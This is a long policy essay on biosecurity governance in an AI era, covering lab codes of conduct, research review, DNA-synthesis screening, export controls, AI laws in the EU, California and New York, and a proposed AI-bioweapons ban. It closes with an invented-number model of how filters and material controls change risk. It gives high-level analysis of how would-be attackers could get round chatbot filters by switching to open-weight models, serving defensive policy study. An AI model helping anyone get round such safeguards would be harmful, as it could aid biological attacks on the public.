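Codes of conduct turn the general norm into duties for working scientists. The best-known model is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a network of the world's science academies published in 2021. The guidelines are voluntary and set out ten principles that institutions can adapt for their own codes, on subjects such as obeying the law, training staff, managing risks during research and taking care over publication.

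A code of conduct costs little and can apply in laboratories that inspectors will never visit. But it only helps if scientists can recognise work that breaches it and report it safely. Training is meant to help them recognise such work, but this is difficult. Many Soviet researchers believed that their own work was innocent, so they would not have thought a code against weapons work applied to them.

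The Soviet programme also shows the value and limits of whistleblowing. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and revealed how large it was, which no procedure under the BWC had done. But the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had been breaking the treaty for more than a decade, and hardly anyone else who understood its purpose had told the outside world. Speaking out was dangerous. Scientists in universities and companies today take a smaller risk but may still lose their careers, so an institution that wants reports has to protect them from retaliation and let them report to someone other than their own superiors.

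Governments have not agreed on whether the BWC Working Group's report should mention the Tianjin guidelines. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that refers to them, but Russia did not support the deletion. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledge" them. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

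Acknowledging the guidelines would have little practical effect, because they are voluntary and laboratories can adopt them whatever the diplomats decide. A mention might help a biosafety officer persuade a reluctant university to adopt a code, especially in a country that has none. Guthrie's report of the exchange gives no reason for the American objection. Since an American university centre helped to write the guidelines, the objection may have more to do with the Chinese name than with the content.

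Codes of conduct have the least effect on the most dangerous people. Having signed one will not deter a scientist who has decided to misuse a laboratory, though colleagues trained to notice odd behaviour might. A government running a secret weapons programme can have all its staff sign a code and tell them the work is defensive.

### Reviewing research before it starts

Many institutions have a committee review dual-use research before they allow it. The committee considers whether the results could help somebody cause harm, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and what precautions the scientists should take. Unlike a code of conduct, this review lets somebody other than the scientist stop the work.

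US rules on risky biological research have changed repeatedly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a set of overlapping policies that the White House combined into one in 2024. Under the new two-level policy, the researchers' own institution would assess lower-risk work, and the government agency funding the research would also weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous work. The policy defined such work by its likely outcome and dropped "gain-of-function", the older term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. Definitions based on particular techniques go out of date quickly, and AI-assisted research is likely to speed this up.

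President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in May 2025, before it had fully taken effect. He also told agencies to stop funding some gain-of-function research, including work in countries with inadequate oversight, and named China as one of them. The replacement was due within 120 days but appeared in July 2026, about ten months late. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, explained its three principles in an article quoted by Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026): some research is too risky to do at all, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they evaluate and report those risks.

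American oversight has mostly been tied to federal funding, so much of the private sector falls outside it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to pass a permanent law that also covers privately funded laboratories. This would also spare scientists some of the uncertainty that comes when successive presidents rewrite the rules.

Committee review works best with honest scientists who have underestimated a risk, because they describe their plans accurately and many will accept a safer design. Someone who intends harm will not submit the plan for review, and may already have lawful access to the material, as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, did.

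Laboratories' own records can help them notice someone misusing their materials or equipment. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), explains that modern laboratories record who enters, what they take from storage and how they use the equipment. Software can compare these records with the usual pattern and flag anything odd for a person to examine. National inspectors visit only periodically, so daily checks could reveal problems between visits.

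Companies already sell laboratory software with such features, but Smith and colleagues found little public documentation of how laboratories use them to oversee staff. The approach also requires managers who want to know what the records show, which is a fair assumption at a university but not at an institute whose government has ordered it to make weapons.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA made to a specified sequence. In gene-synthesis screening, the company that makes the DNA checks what was ordered and who the customer is. Companies began screening voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that the technology could be misused, and private organisations had developed screening software for the industry by the mid-2000s.

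The software compares an order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A matching order can still be legal, because vaccine developers and public health laboratories need some of these sequences, so the company should find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Under US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, everyone who supplies or passes on such material should verify the recipient and record the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, should also check both their customers and what the machines are about to make.

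DNA synthesis is an attractive place for a control because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. A DNA company also has information that a chatbot developer usually lacks, such as the customer's name, institution and delivery address. Its staff still have to judge whether the customer's stated purpose is true, and nearly all the orders they question will be innocent.

### Who has to screen

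The United States has used federal research funding to spread screening. A framework from April 2024 required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened, as described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

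NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the policy changes the 2024 framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening software and the suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years and report orders they cannot clear up. The organisations that run the screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

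An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their scientists buy, though some may become so cautious that they delay ordinary purchases.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding from Congress.

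NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, one from each chamber, into a law that covers every supplier. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports a similar approach. It describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would make screening compulsory for any company selling to American customers and subject those companies to audits and to tests by people posing as attackers.

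The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also mentions an initiative in New Zealand, but expects the American market to have the most influence. If foreign companies have to screen to sell to Americans, many may screen all their orders, and no treaty would be necessary. This is plausible for companies that export, but American rules would have little effect on foreign companies that sell only in their home market.

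Nobody appears to have published a reliable measurement of how much of the world market takes part in screening. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by the same year (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the industry only just met both targets, and the 90 per cent applied to the companies that screen, about 72 per cent of companies would have effective screening. The share of orders screened effectively could differ, because a few large companies can account for much of the trade.

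Monrad and colleagues want legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and they want public information to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is useful because a refused order may be reported to the police. But it also means that the public cannot see which companies screen well and has to trust the government to know.

Screening is most effective against people without a laboratory career, who have no obvious reason to order the material they need and no institution to vouch for them. A trained insider may have an employer that passes every check and a job that explains the order, or may already work with the pathogen. A state with its own biotechnology industry can have the DNA made domestically, under rules it writes and enforces itself.

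### Support from both camps

Screening has more support across the two camps than any safeguard on AI models. On 3 June 2026, scientists, security specialists and former White House officials published an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation helped organise the letter.

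Some of these signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Screening places duties on DNA companies, not on AI developers. DNA companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. This doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but it is a reason for NIST, rather than the companies, to decide what counts as adequate screening.

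Sceptics about AI have more mixed reasons to support screening. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that buying DNA is an early step in a long process, so controlling it leaves most of the difficulty unchanged. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts DNA synthesis among the technologies whose dangers commentators have exaggerated, and she objects to regulation as the first response to a new technology. But even if AI has not made weapons easy to build, screening is worth having if a few people could do the rest of the work, and it burdens honest scientists much less than a ban on the technology would. NTI, which also campaigns for a stronger BWC, supports screening for much the same reasons.

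### How export licences work

Export controls apply when goods or knowledge cross a border. Article III of the BWC bars members from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and most members carry out this duty through licensing.

In the export control system that Smith and colleagues describe, a government publishes lists of sensitive items, including equipment, software and technical information, defined by technical specifications. Anyone exporting a listed item, whether a company or a university, must apply for a licence. Officials consider what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is going to a forbidden use or a restricted customer. This rule resembles the BWC's general purpose criterion because it depends on what the item is for.

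Some export licences cover multiple sales, so exporters don't have to apply for each one. A global licence covers repeated exports of certain items to certain customers over a set period. A general licence lets any exporter who meets its conditions send specified items to specified countries, and requires the exporter only to keep records and declare how they have used the licence. Both leave officials more time for doubtful cases.

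Many countries take their export-control lists from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among about 40 governments. It dates from 1985, when Iraq was using chemical weapons made with imported ingredients. Its members agree on common lists and guidelines so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply go to another. The guidelines are not binding, and each government decides for itself whether to grant each licence.

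AI may help with export-control paperwork. South Korea already uses software to help classify many nuclear items, and Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that answers questions about its export rules. However, Smith and colleagues report that ordinary chatbots often misclassify products when given the law and a technical description, because they lose track of the conditions and exceptions. Tools that ask the exporter a series of questions and pass difficult cases to a specialist seem more promising, though an official still has to make the final decision.

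### Making a programme harder to assemble

A state with money can often buy elsewhere if one supplier refuses. For this reason, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif doubt in their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that controls on materials or knowledge will stop states. Yassif and two co-authors are more hopeful about using controls against terrorists, who have fewer resources.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls are useful even when the buyer eventually gets everything. A secret programme that cannot order what it wants from one good supplier has to collect equipment and materials from several, and these may not work together or suit the job. Its scientists then have to do extra research and experiments to make them fit, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and creates new management problems.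 This may delay the programme or stop it from getting any further.

Her argument fits the history of Stepnogorsk, where adapting an existing process took three years even with the original designers' help and a superpower's resources. A programme limited to what it could buy in secret would probably take longer. The comparison is indirect, because foreign export controls did not cause the delay at Stepnogorsk. It is also hard to separate the effects of poor equipment from those of poor management in any programme, and Iraq's had both problems.

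Export licensing, a control favoured by arms-control scholars, makes a weapons programme solve more technical problems, such as adapting a process to unfamiliar equipment. AI could reduce this effect if it became good at helping scientists with this. That help depends more on a mentor's kind of judgement than on looking up facts, and tests suggest that AI agents are still relatively weak at choosing the next experiment. A chatbot's refusal to help with these problems would support the export control.

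Export controls can hinder covert programmes that rely on imports. They do much less against a state whose own companies make the equipment, because nothing has to cross a border. They also don't stop an insider whose employer has already bought everything lawfully, or a small group that can get what it needs domestically.

### The objection from importing countries

Many developing countries regard export controls as a barrier to peaceful science. Article X of the BWC promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. When a public health laboratory cannot get equipment, or waits months for it, its staff may feel that richer members have broken that promise. Importing countries therefore want a way to challenge export refusals, but exporters have resisted this in the talks on strengthening the BWC.

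The importers' complaint about who makes the rules is fair, because a country outside the Australia Group has no vote on lists that affect what it can buy, and a refusal may rest on intelligence that the exporter will not share. But a right to overrule refusals would be dangerous, because a government with a secret weapons programme would use it too. Some complaints are actually about sanctions, which governments often impose for reasons unrelated to biology. Smith and colleagues note that sanctions and export controls can create overlapping duties for the same exporter, so a laboratory whose order is refused may not know which was responsible.

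Countries can change sides in this argument. India, long a critic of supplier groups, joined the Australia Group in 2018. Its biotechnology industry had grown, so the country had more to export and more reason to want a reputation as a careful supplier.

Other governments would struggle to run a licensing system even if they wanted one. According to figures from Smith and colleagues, 185 of the 193 UN members have submitted the first report that Security Council Resolution 1540 requires, but only 38 have submitted a plan for carrying out the resolution. The researchers attribute such gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance.

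The aid programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants to expand, including one run by the US State Department, could help importers as well as exporters. Officials in a selling country have less reason to refuse a licence if they trust the buyer's government to stop the equipment from being passed on.

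## Legal duties for AI developers and the proposed AI-bioweapons ban

Exporting listed equipment without a licence is illegal, but until recently an AI company that switched off its biology filters would have broken only its own commitments. The European Union, California and New York have since written some of these commitments into law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

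### The laws so far

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties.

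The Act contains little about biology. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or convince the Commission in some other way. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, one of which is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Much like the companies' own thresholds, this category covers both making an attack easier for newcomers and making it more harmful. Each signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, reports to the Commission on a model before releasing it, and normally has outside specialists test it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

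These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for ignoring them until August 2026. It can also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, though already downloaded copies of an open model would remain.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits "catastrophic risk". That term includes the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An attack like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, would fall below that threshold.

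SB 53 also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so in effect it covers only help that is close to uplift.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version relies on disclosure instead.

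| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

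For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million. A $1 million fine under the American laws would be less than half an hour's revenue, so those laws depend more on publicity and the threat of further lawsuits.

None of these laws specifies a level of biological capability at which a developer must withhold a model. Companies still set their own thresholds, and a framework could comply with SB 53 even if its threshold were as vague as Mowshowitz found Anthropic's to be. But a company that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, which should make it harder to move a threshold quietly.

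Most biological design tools fall outside these laws, because the Commission's guidelines cover models that generate language, images or video, and few university laboratories meet the $500 million revenue threshold. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time the thief may have published the weights. The European code is better on this point because it calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach.

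Congress could override both state laws. President Trump has wanted it to, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must obey SB 53 unless a judge or Congress intervenes. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing, which federal law did not yet require. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

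### The Security Council and the Trump–Xi summit

Amodei spoke to the Security Council by video on 23 September 2026, at a meeting France convened. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for narrow agreements to begin with, such as the proposed AI-bioweapons ban. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), he also wanted countries to work out how to verify models' capabilities and to set common testing standards.

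At the UN Security Council meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure that would constrain AI.

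President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. A few days earlier, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, which would have been much harder to discuss. The leaders accepted the idea of an incident channel and set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

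The summit produced nothing specific on biological weapons. Xinhua's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention biology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* still valued the new working groups because they could stop a dispute from escalating.

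Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention biological weapons. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

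### What a ban would add

Taken literally, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would forbid nothing new. The general purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already covers such weapons whatever tools their makers use. Since 1990, American law has also made it a crime to knowingly develop them or to knowingly help a foreign state or organisation do so.

A separate ban could weaken the existing one. A government might argue that if states needed a new agreement to cover AI, the BWC did not already cover it and does not cover later technologies either. States could avoid this by declaring that the new text only restates what the BWC already prohibits. They could also state at the 2027 BWC review conference that the convention already covers AI. This would take one sentence and no new treaty, but any member could block it.

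The BWC leaves a gap for people who have no hostile purpose. A company that releases a model with strong biological abilities does not intend to make a weapon, so it breaks neither the treaty's central ban nor a criminal law that requires knowledge, even if the model later helps a terrorist. An international agreement would be useful if it settled what Article IV's duty to prevent biological weapons requires of a country where companies train powerful models.

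The proposed ban could, for instance, require each government to make developers test models for dangerous biological capabilities, secure the weights of models that have them, and maintain filters on any public service. European and Californian law already contain some suitable wording. The main benefit would be applying the same rules to competitors in different countries. Bengio's licensing proposal would be stricter because companies would need permission before acting. Licensing would suit a handful of very capable models better than the thousands of small ones that universities produce, and the government would need experts to judge applications.

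Shared testing has an advantage over BWC inspections because a tester can question a model and grade its answers, which would make an agreement about what models can do easier to check than one about what people intend. Such tests would still miss any model that a government kept secret. The most informative questions are also sensitive because they reveal which biological problems the examiners consider dangerous. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, would avoid some of this difficulty, but each side would have to trust the other's results.

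The two countries would also start with unequal access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American specialists can download and test them without China's permission, while Chinese specialists cannot do the same with the closed American models. The United States would therefore have to offer more access than it received, or persuade China to accept the findings of a tester that both trusted.

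Incident alerts would require less of governments than either of these measures. If a company found a terrorist group seeking biological help through accounts in several countries, a direct channel between governments could save days. It would work less well for the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, which involved scientists at institutions linked to adversarial states. An American official who warned Beijing about a Chinese laboratory might tip off the laboratory's own sponsor. The channel is therefore most promising against private groups that both governments fear, and they would need to specify in advance that such cases count as incidents.

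### Could governments agree?

In August 2026, before the Security Council meeting, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argued that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons were disconnected from reality. He wrote that a deal requires a small number of parties who share a sense of the threat and agree to do something about it.

On the first condition, he compares AI with nuclear weapons. Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War, and they saw in the Cuban Missile Crisis how another might start. AI has produced no comparable shock. But analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) say terrorists using AI could endanger both China and the United States. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University agreed that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but thought aggressive joint action would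 be very difficult because both believe in AI's competitive value.

The BWC is a better reply to Lewis, because states evidently did not need a shared fright to negotiate it. They did so after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, without a biological equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. However, the Soviet Union joined and then expanded its secret programme, which suggests that governments can sign a ban without sharing the view of the weapons that leads others to comply. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way, particularly if no one could verify compliance.

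Lewis's second objection is that China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China believes it can manage those risks without pausing development. This objection is now partly out of date. Within a month of his article, China had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). These agreements are modest, and none limits what an AI developer may do. But China's opposition to a pause is weak evidence that it would refuse a rule on biological testing and filters, because such a rule would not require anyone to pause development.

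The United States may be the more reluctant party. Kratsios told the Council that America did not want new global structures, and Washington would have trouble asking Beijing to impose duties that Congress had not imposed at home. Lewis himself says legislation can help if it makes American proposals more credible. Public opinion seems to be a smaller obstacle. In a YouGov poll NTI helped commission, nearly 80 per cent of registered American voters said that working with China against catastrophic nuclear, AI and bioterrorism threats served national security. The question did not mention any concession the United States would have to make in return, so this support may be shallow.

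Lewis also worries that China would use negotiations to slow American progress. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An AI agreement with a threshold based on computing power could have a similar effect, because American companies have far more chips and would cross it sooner. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its 2024 V3 model with roughly a third of the computing that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. A threshold based on measured biological ability would be fairer, though harder to write. Talks can also benefit the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say that AI safety discussions give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

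Lewis's third objection is that every added participant makes agreement harder. He therefore thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to begin, and he does not want company executives to take part as the equals of states. Amodei's appeal fits neither preference, because he heads a company and addressed a UN body. The long deadlock over the BWC supports Lewis's objection.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would still cover most of the companies able to train a leading model, because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, according to figures Gomes cites. Other states could join later. Another route is the Security Council, which imposed Resolution 1540 on every country in 2004. A similar resolution on AI developers would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. That means persuading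 far fewer governments than in the BWC talks, but they include Russia, which has obstructed those talks, and the United States, whose government opposes new structures. Many countries have also been slow to carry out Resolution 1540.

Lewis concludes that governments should ask what they need to add to existing treaties such as the BWC. Duties on developers would be one such addition, and would avoid most of the risks of a second ban.

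### How a rival might see it

Nathan Paxton of NTI warns that the race for AI may itself give states a reason to want biological weapons. Americans from Senator Ted Cruz to Amodei call for the United States to keep its lead and shut China out of the gains, while prominent figures say AI has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. Paxton suggests that Chinese officials may see exclusion from such a technology as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington offers.

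He relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders usually assume the worst about a rival's actions and let suspicion in one area spread to others. China's fear of American economic power might therefore change its judgement about whether the United States wants a biological weapon. If China then started defensive work in secret, American officials would grow suspicious too. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack.

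Paxton offers this as a possibility and cites no evidence that Chinese officials have reached such a conclusion. Russia's accusations against the United States give some reason for doubt, since Cross and Carus know of no country that responded to them by starting a programme. But a government may not believe the accusations it makes for propaganda, and a sincere fear could have more effect.

His warning also applies to advocates of model safeguards. If American companies refuse dangerous requests from the public while giving vetted American institutions a less restricted model, foreign governments can see that the ability exists and that they cannot have it. They cannot tell whether a biodefence laboratory is using the model for vaccines. Amodei argues for both an American lead and an agreement on biological weapons, and China may find the second argument less convincing because of the first.

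Publishing the rules should help, because a rival can read a law or a company's safety framework but not a private promise. Yet the laws exempt the users a rival would fear most. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, and SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Governments could narrow this gap without a new treaty by using the yearly declarations that BWC members already exchange to describe how their biodefence laboratories use AI. A state could lie about this, as it can in the present declarations, but honest governments currently have no agreed place to report it.

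## Which measure acts on which barrier

Some of these measures could stop a beginner but would barely slow a government, and others do the reverse. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, suggests working out how a biological harm comes about and then choosing policies that intervene at different points in that process. The five barriers make it possible to compare the measures by where they intervene.

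The table rates how much each measure, if in place and working, would raise a barrier against lone actors, organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and states. A rating is "measured" if an experiment tested the measure, or the help it withholds, on software or on people standing in for attackers. It is "argued" if it rests on history, disclosed cases or how the measure works, and "assumed" if it is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

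| Measure | Barriers it acts on | Lone actors | Organised groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot refusals and classifiers | Written knowledge, some skill | Some (measured) | Some (argued) | Little (argued) |
| Account monitoring | Motive, through the risk of discovery | Some (assumed) | Some (argued) | Little (argued) |
| Withholding weights | Written knowledge, some skill | Some (argued) | Some (argued) | Little (argued) |
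| Filtering training data | Written knowledge | Some (measured) | Little (assumed) | None (argued) |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Materials | Large (argued) | Some (argued) | Little (argued) |
| Export controls | Materials, skill | Little (argued) | Some (assumed) | Some (argued) |
| Laboratory norms and research review | Motive, skill | Little (argued) | Some (argued) | Little (argued) |
| National criminal law | Motive | Little (assumed) | Some (argued) | None (argued) |
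| BWC ban and inspections | Motive, organisational skill | Little (assumed) | Little (argued) | Some (argued) |
| Outbreak detection and response | Motive, delivery | Some (assumed) | Some (assumed) | Some (argued) |

Only two of the 30 ratings are based on measurements, and both measurements are indirect. For chatbots, researchers measured how much AI helped novices, but not how much real filters reduce that help. For training data, they measured what small models had failed to learn, without involving any would-be attackers.

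The case for gene-synthesis screening rests mostly on argument, although researchers have tested the software. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that four common screening tools, after updates, still missed an average of 3 per cent of potentially dangerous sequences. This result is encouraging for the software but is little evidence of how well suppliers judge their customers.

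Better measurements will take time. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, specialists pointed out that biological data vary from place to place and that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both make it hard to measure how well people would do without AI, and so how much AI adds.

The ratings for lone actors assume an outsider. Most of these ratings would drop to "little" against a trained insider such as Bruce Ivins, who already had the skill and lawful access to the material. Scientific review under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and legal duties on companies, both covered in earlier sections, have no row because they work through other measures. Scientific review can show governments which barriers are weakening, and legal duties can make a company keep its filters running.

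Difficulty has mainly held back private attackers, while states have held back because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes. Measures that add difficulty therefore work best against private attackers, and measures that make states less interested in having the weapons are more useful against states.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a person who wants a biological weapon has a 20% chance of getting the written knowledge, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of acquiring the skill and a 10% chance of delivering the weapon. These numbers are invented. If the chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

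Now suppose AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 0.4. The risk doubles to 2 in 1,000, even though knowledge was not the hardest barrier. If a filter then stops half of these people from getting the AI's help, their chance returns to 0.2, the average chance falls to 0.3, and the risk falls to 1.5 in 1,000.

However, the people the filter blocks can use another model. If four-fifths of them switch to an equally good open-weight model, only one person in ten goes without AI, and the risk is 1.9 in 1,000. Most of the filter's reduction in risk is then lost, even though it blocks as many people as before.

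A filter on the best closed model reduces risk more when open models are further behind. If the open model raised the chance of getting the knowledge only to 0.3, the risk would be 1.7 in 1,000 with the same amount of switching. This dependence is a reason to combine filters with some restraint in releasing weights.

Controls on materials can offset AI's help even if the model has no filter. Halving the chance of getting materials, from 0.5 to 0.25, would bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of acquiring the skill or of delivering the weapon would have the same effect.

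Motive affects the number of attempts. If 500 people each tried with a 2 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes would be one, and halving the number of people who tried would reduce it to 0.5. Lack of motive already seems to prevent many attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that many more people have advanced biological training than 25 years ago, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that having the skill "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

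A measure can therefore matter without acting on the hardest barrier. Its value depends on how much it changes the chance of passing a barrier, in proportion, and on how easily people can switch to something it does not cover. The exception is when the hardest barrier is almost impassable. If the chance of acquiring the skill were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10, AI would still double the risk, but only from one in a million to two in a million, so a filter could prevent very little.

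### Linked barriers and unequal attacks

The example leaves out that the same people often have both the knowledge and the skill, which could change its conclusions. If, among 100 would-be attackers, ten are trained biologists with both, ten have only the knowledge, and 80 have neither, the average chances are still 0.2 for knowledge and 0.1 for skill. But the ten biologists need only materials and delivery, so the overall risk is 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

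If AI then gives the knowledge to 20 of the 80 people who have neither knowledge nor skill, the risk does not change, because they still lack the skill. In this case, which sceptics about AI have in mind, a filter would not reduce the risk, but halving access to materials would still halve it.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If AI also acts as a mentor and doubles the chance of acquiring the skill, the risk in the original example rises to 4 in 1,000. A filter that stops half of the users, with no switching, would lower it to 2.5 in 1,000, preventing three times as many successes as when AI supplied only knowledge.

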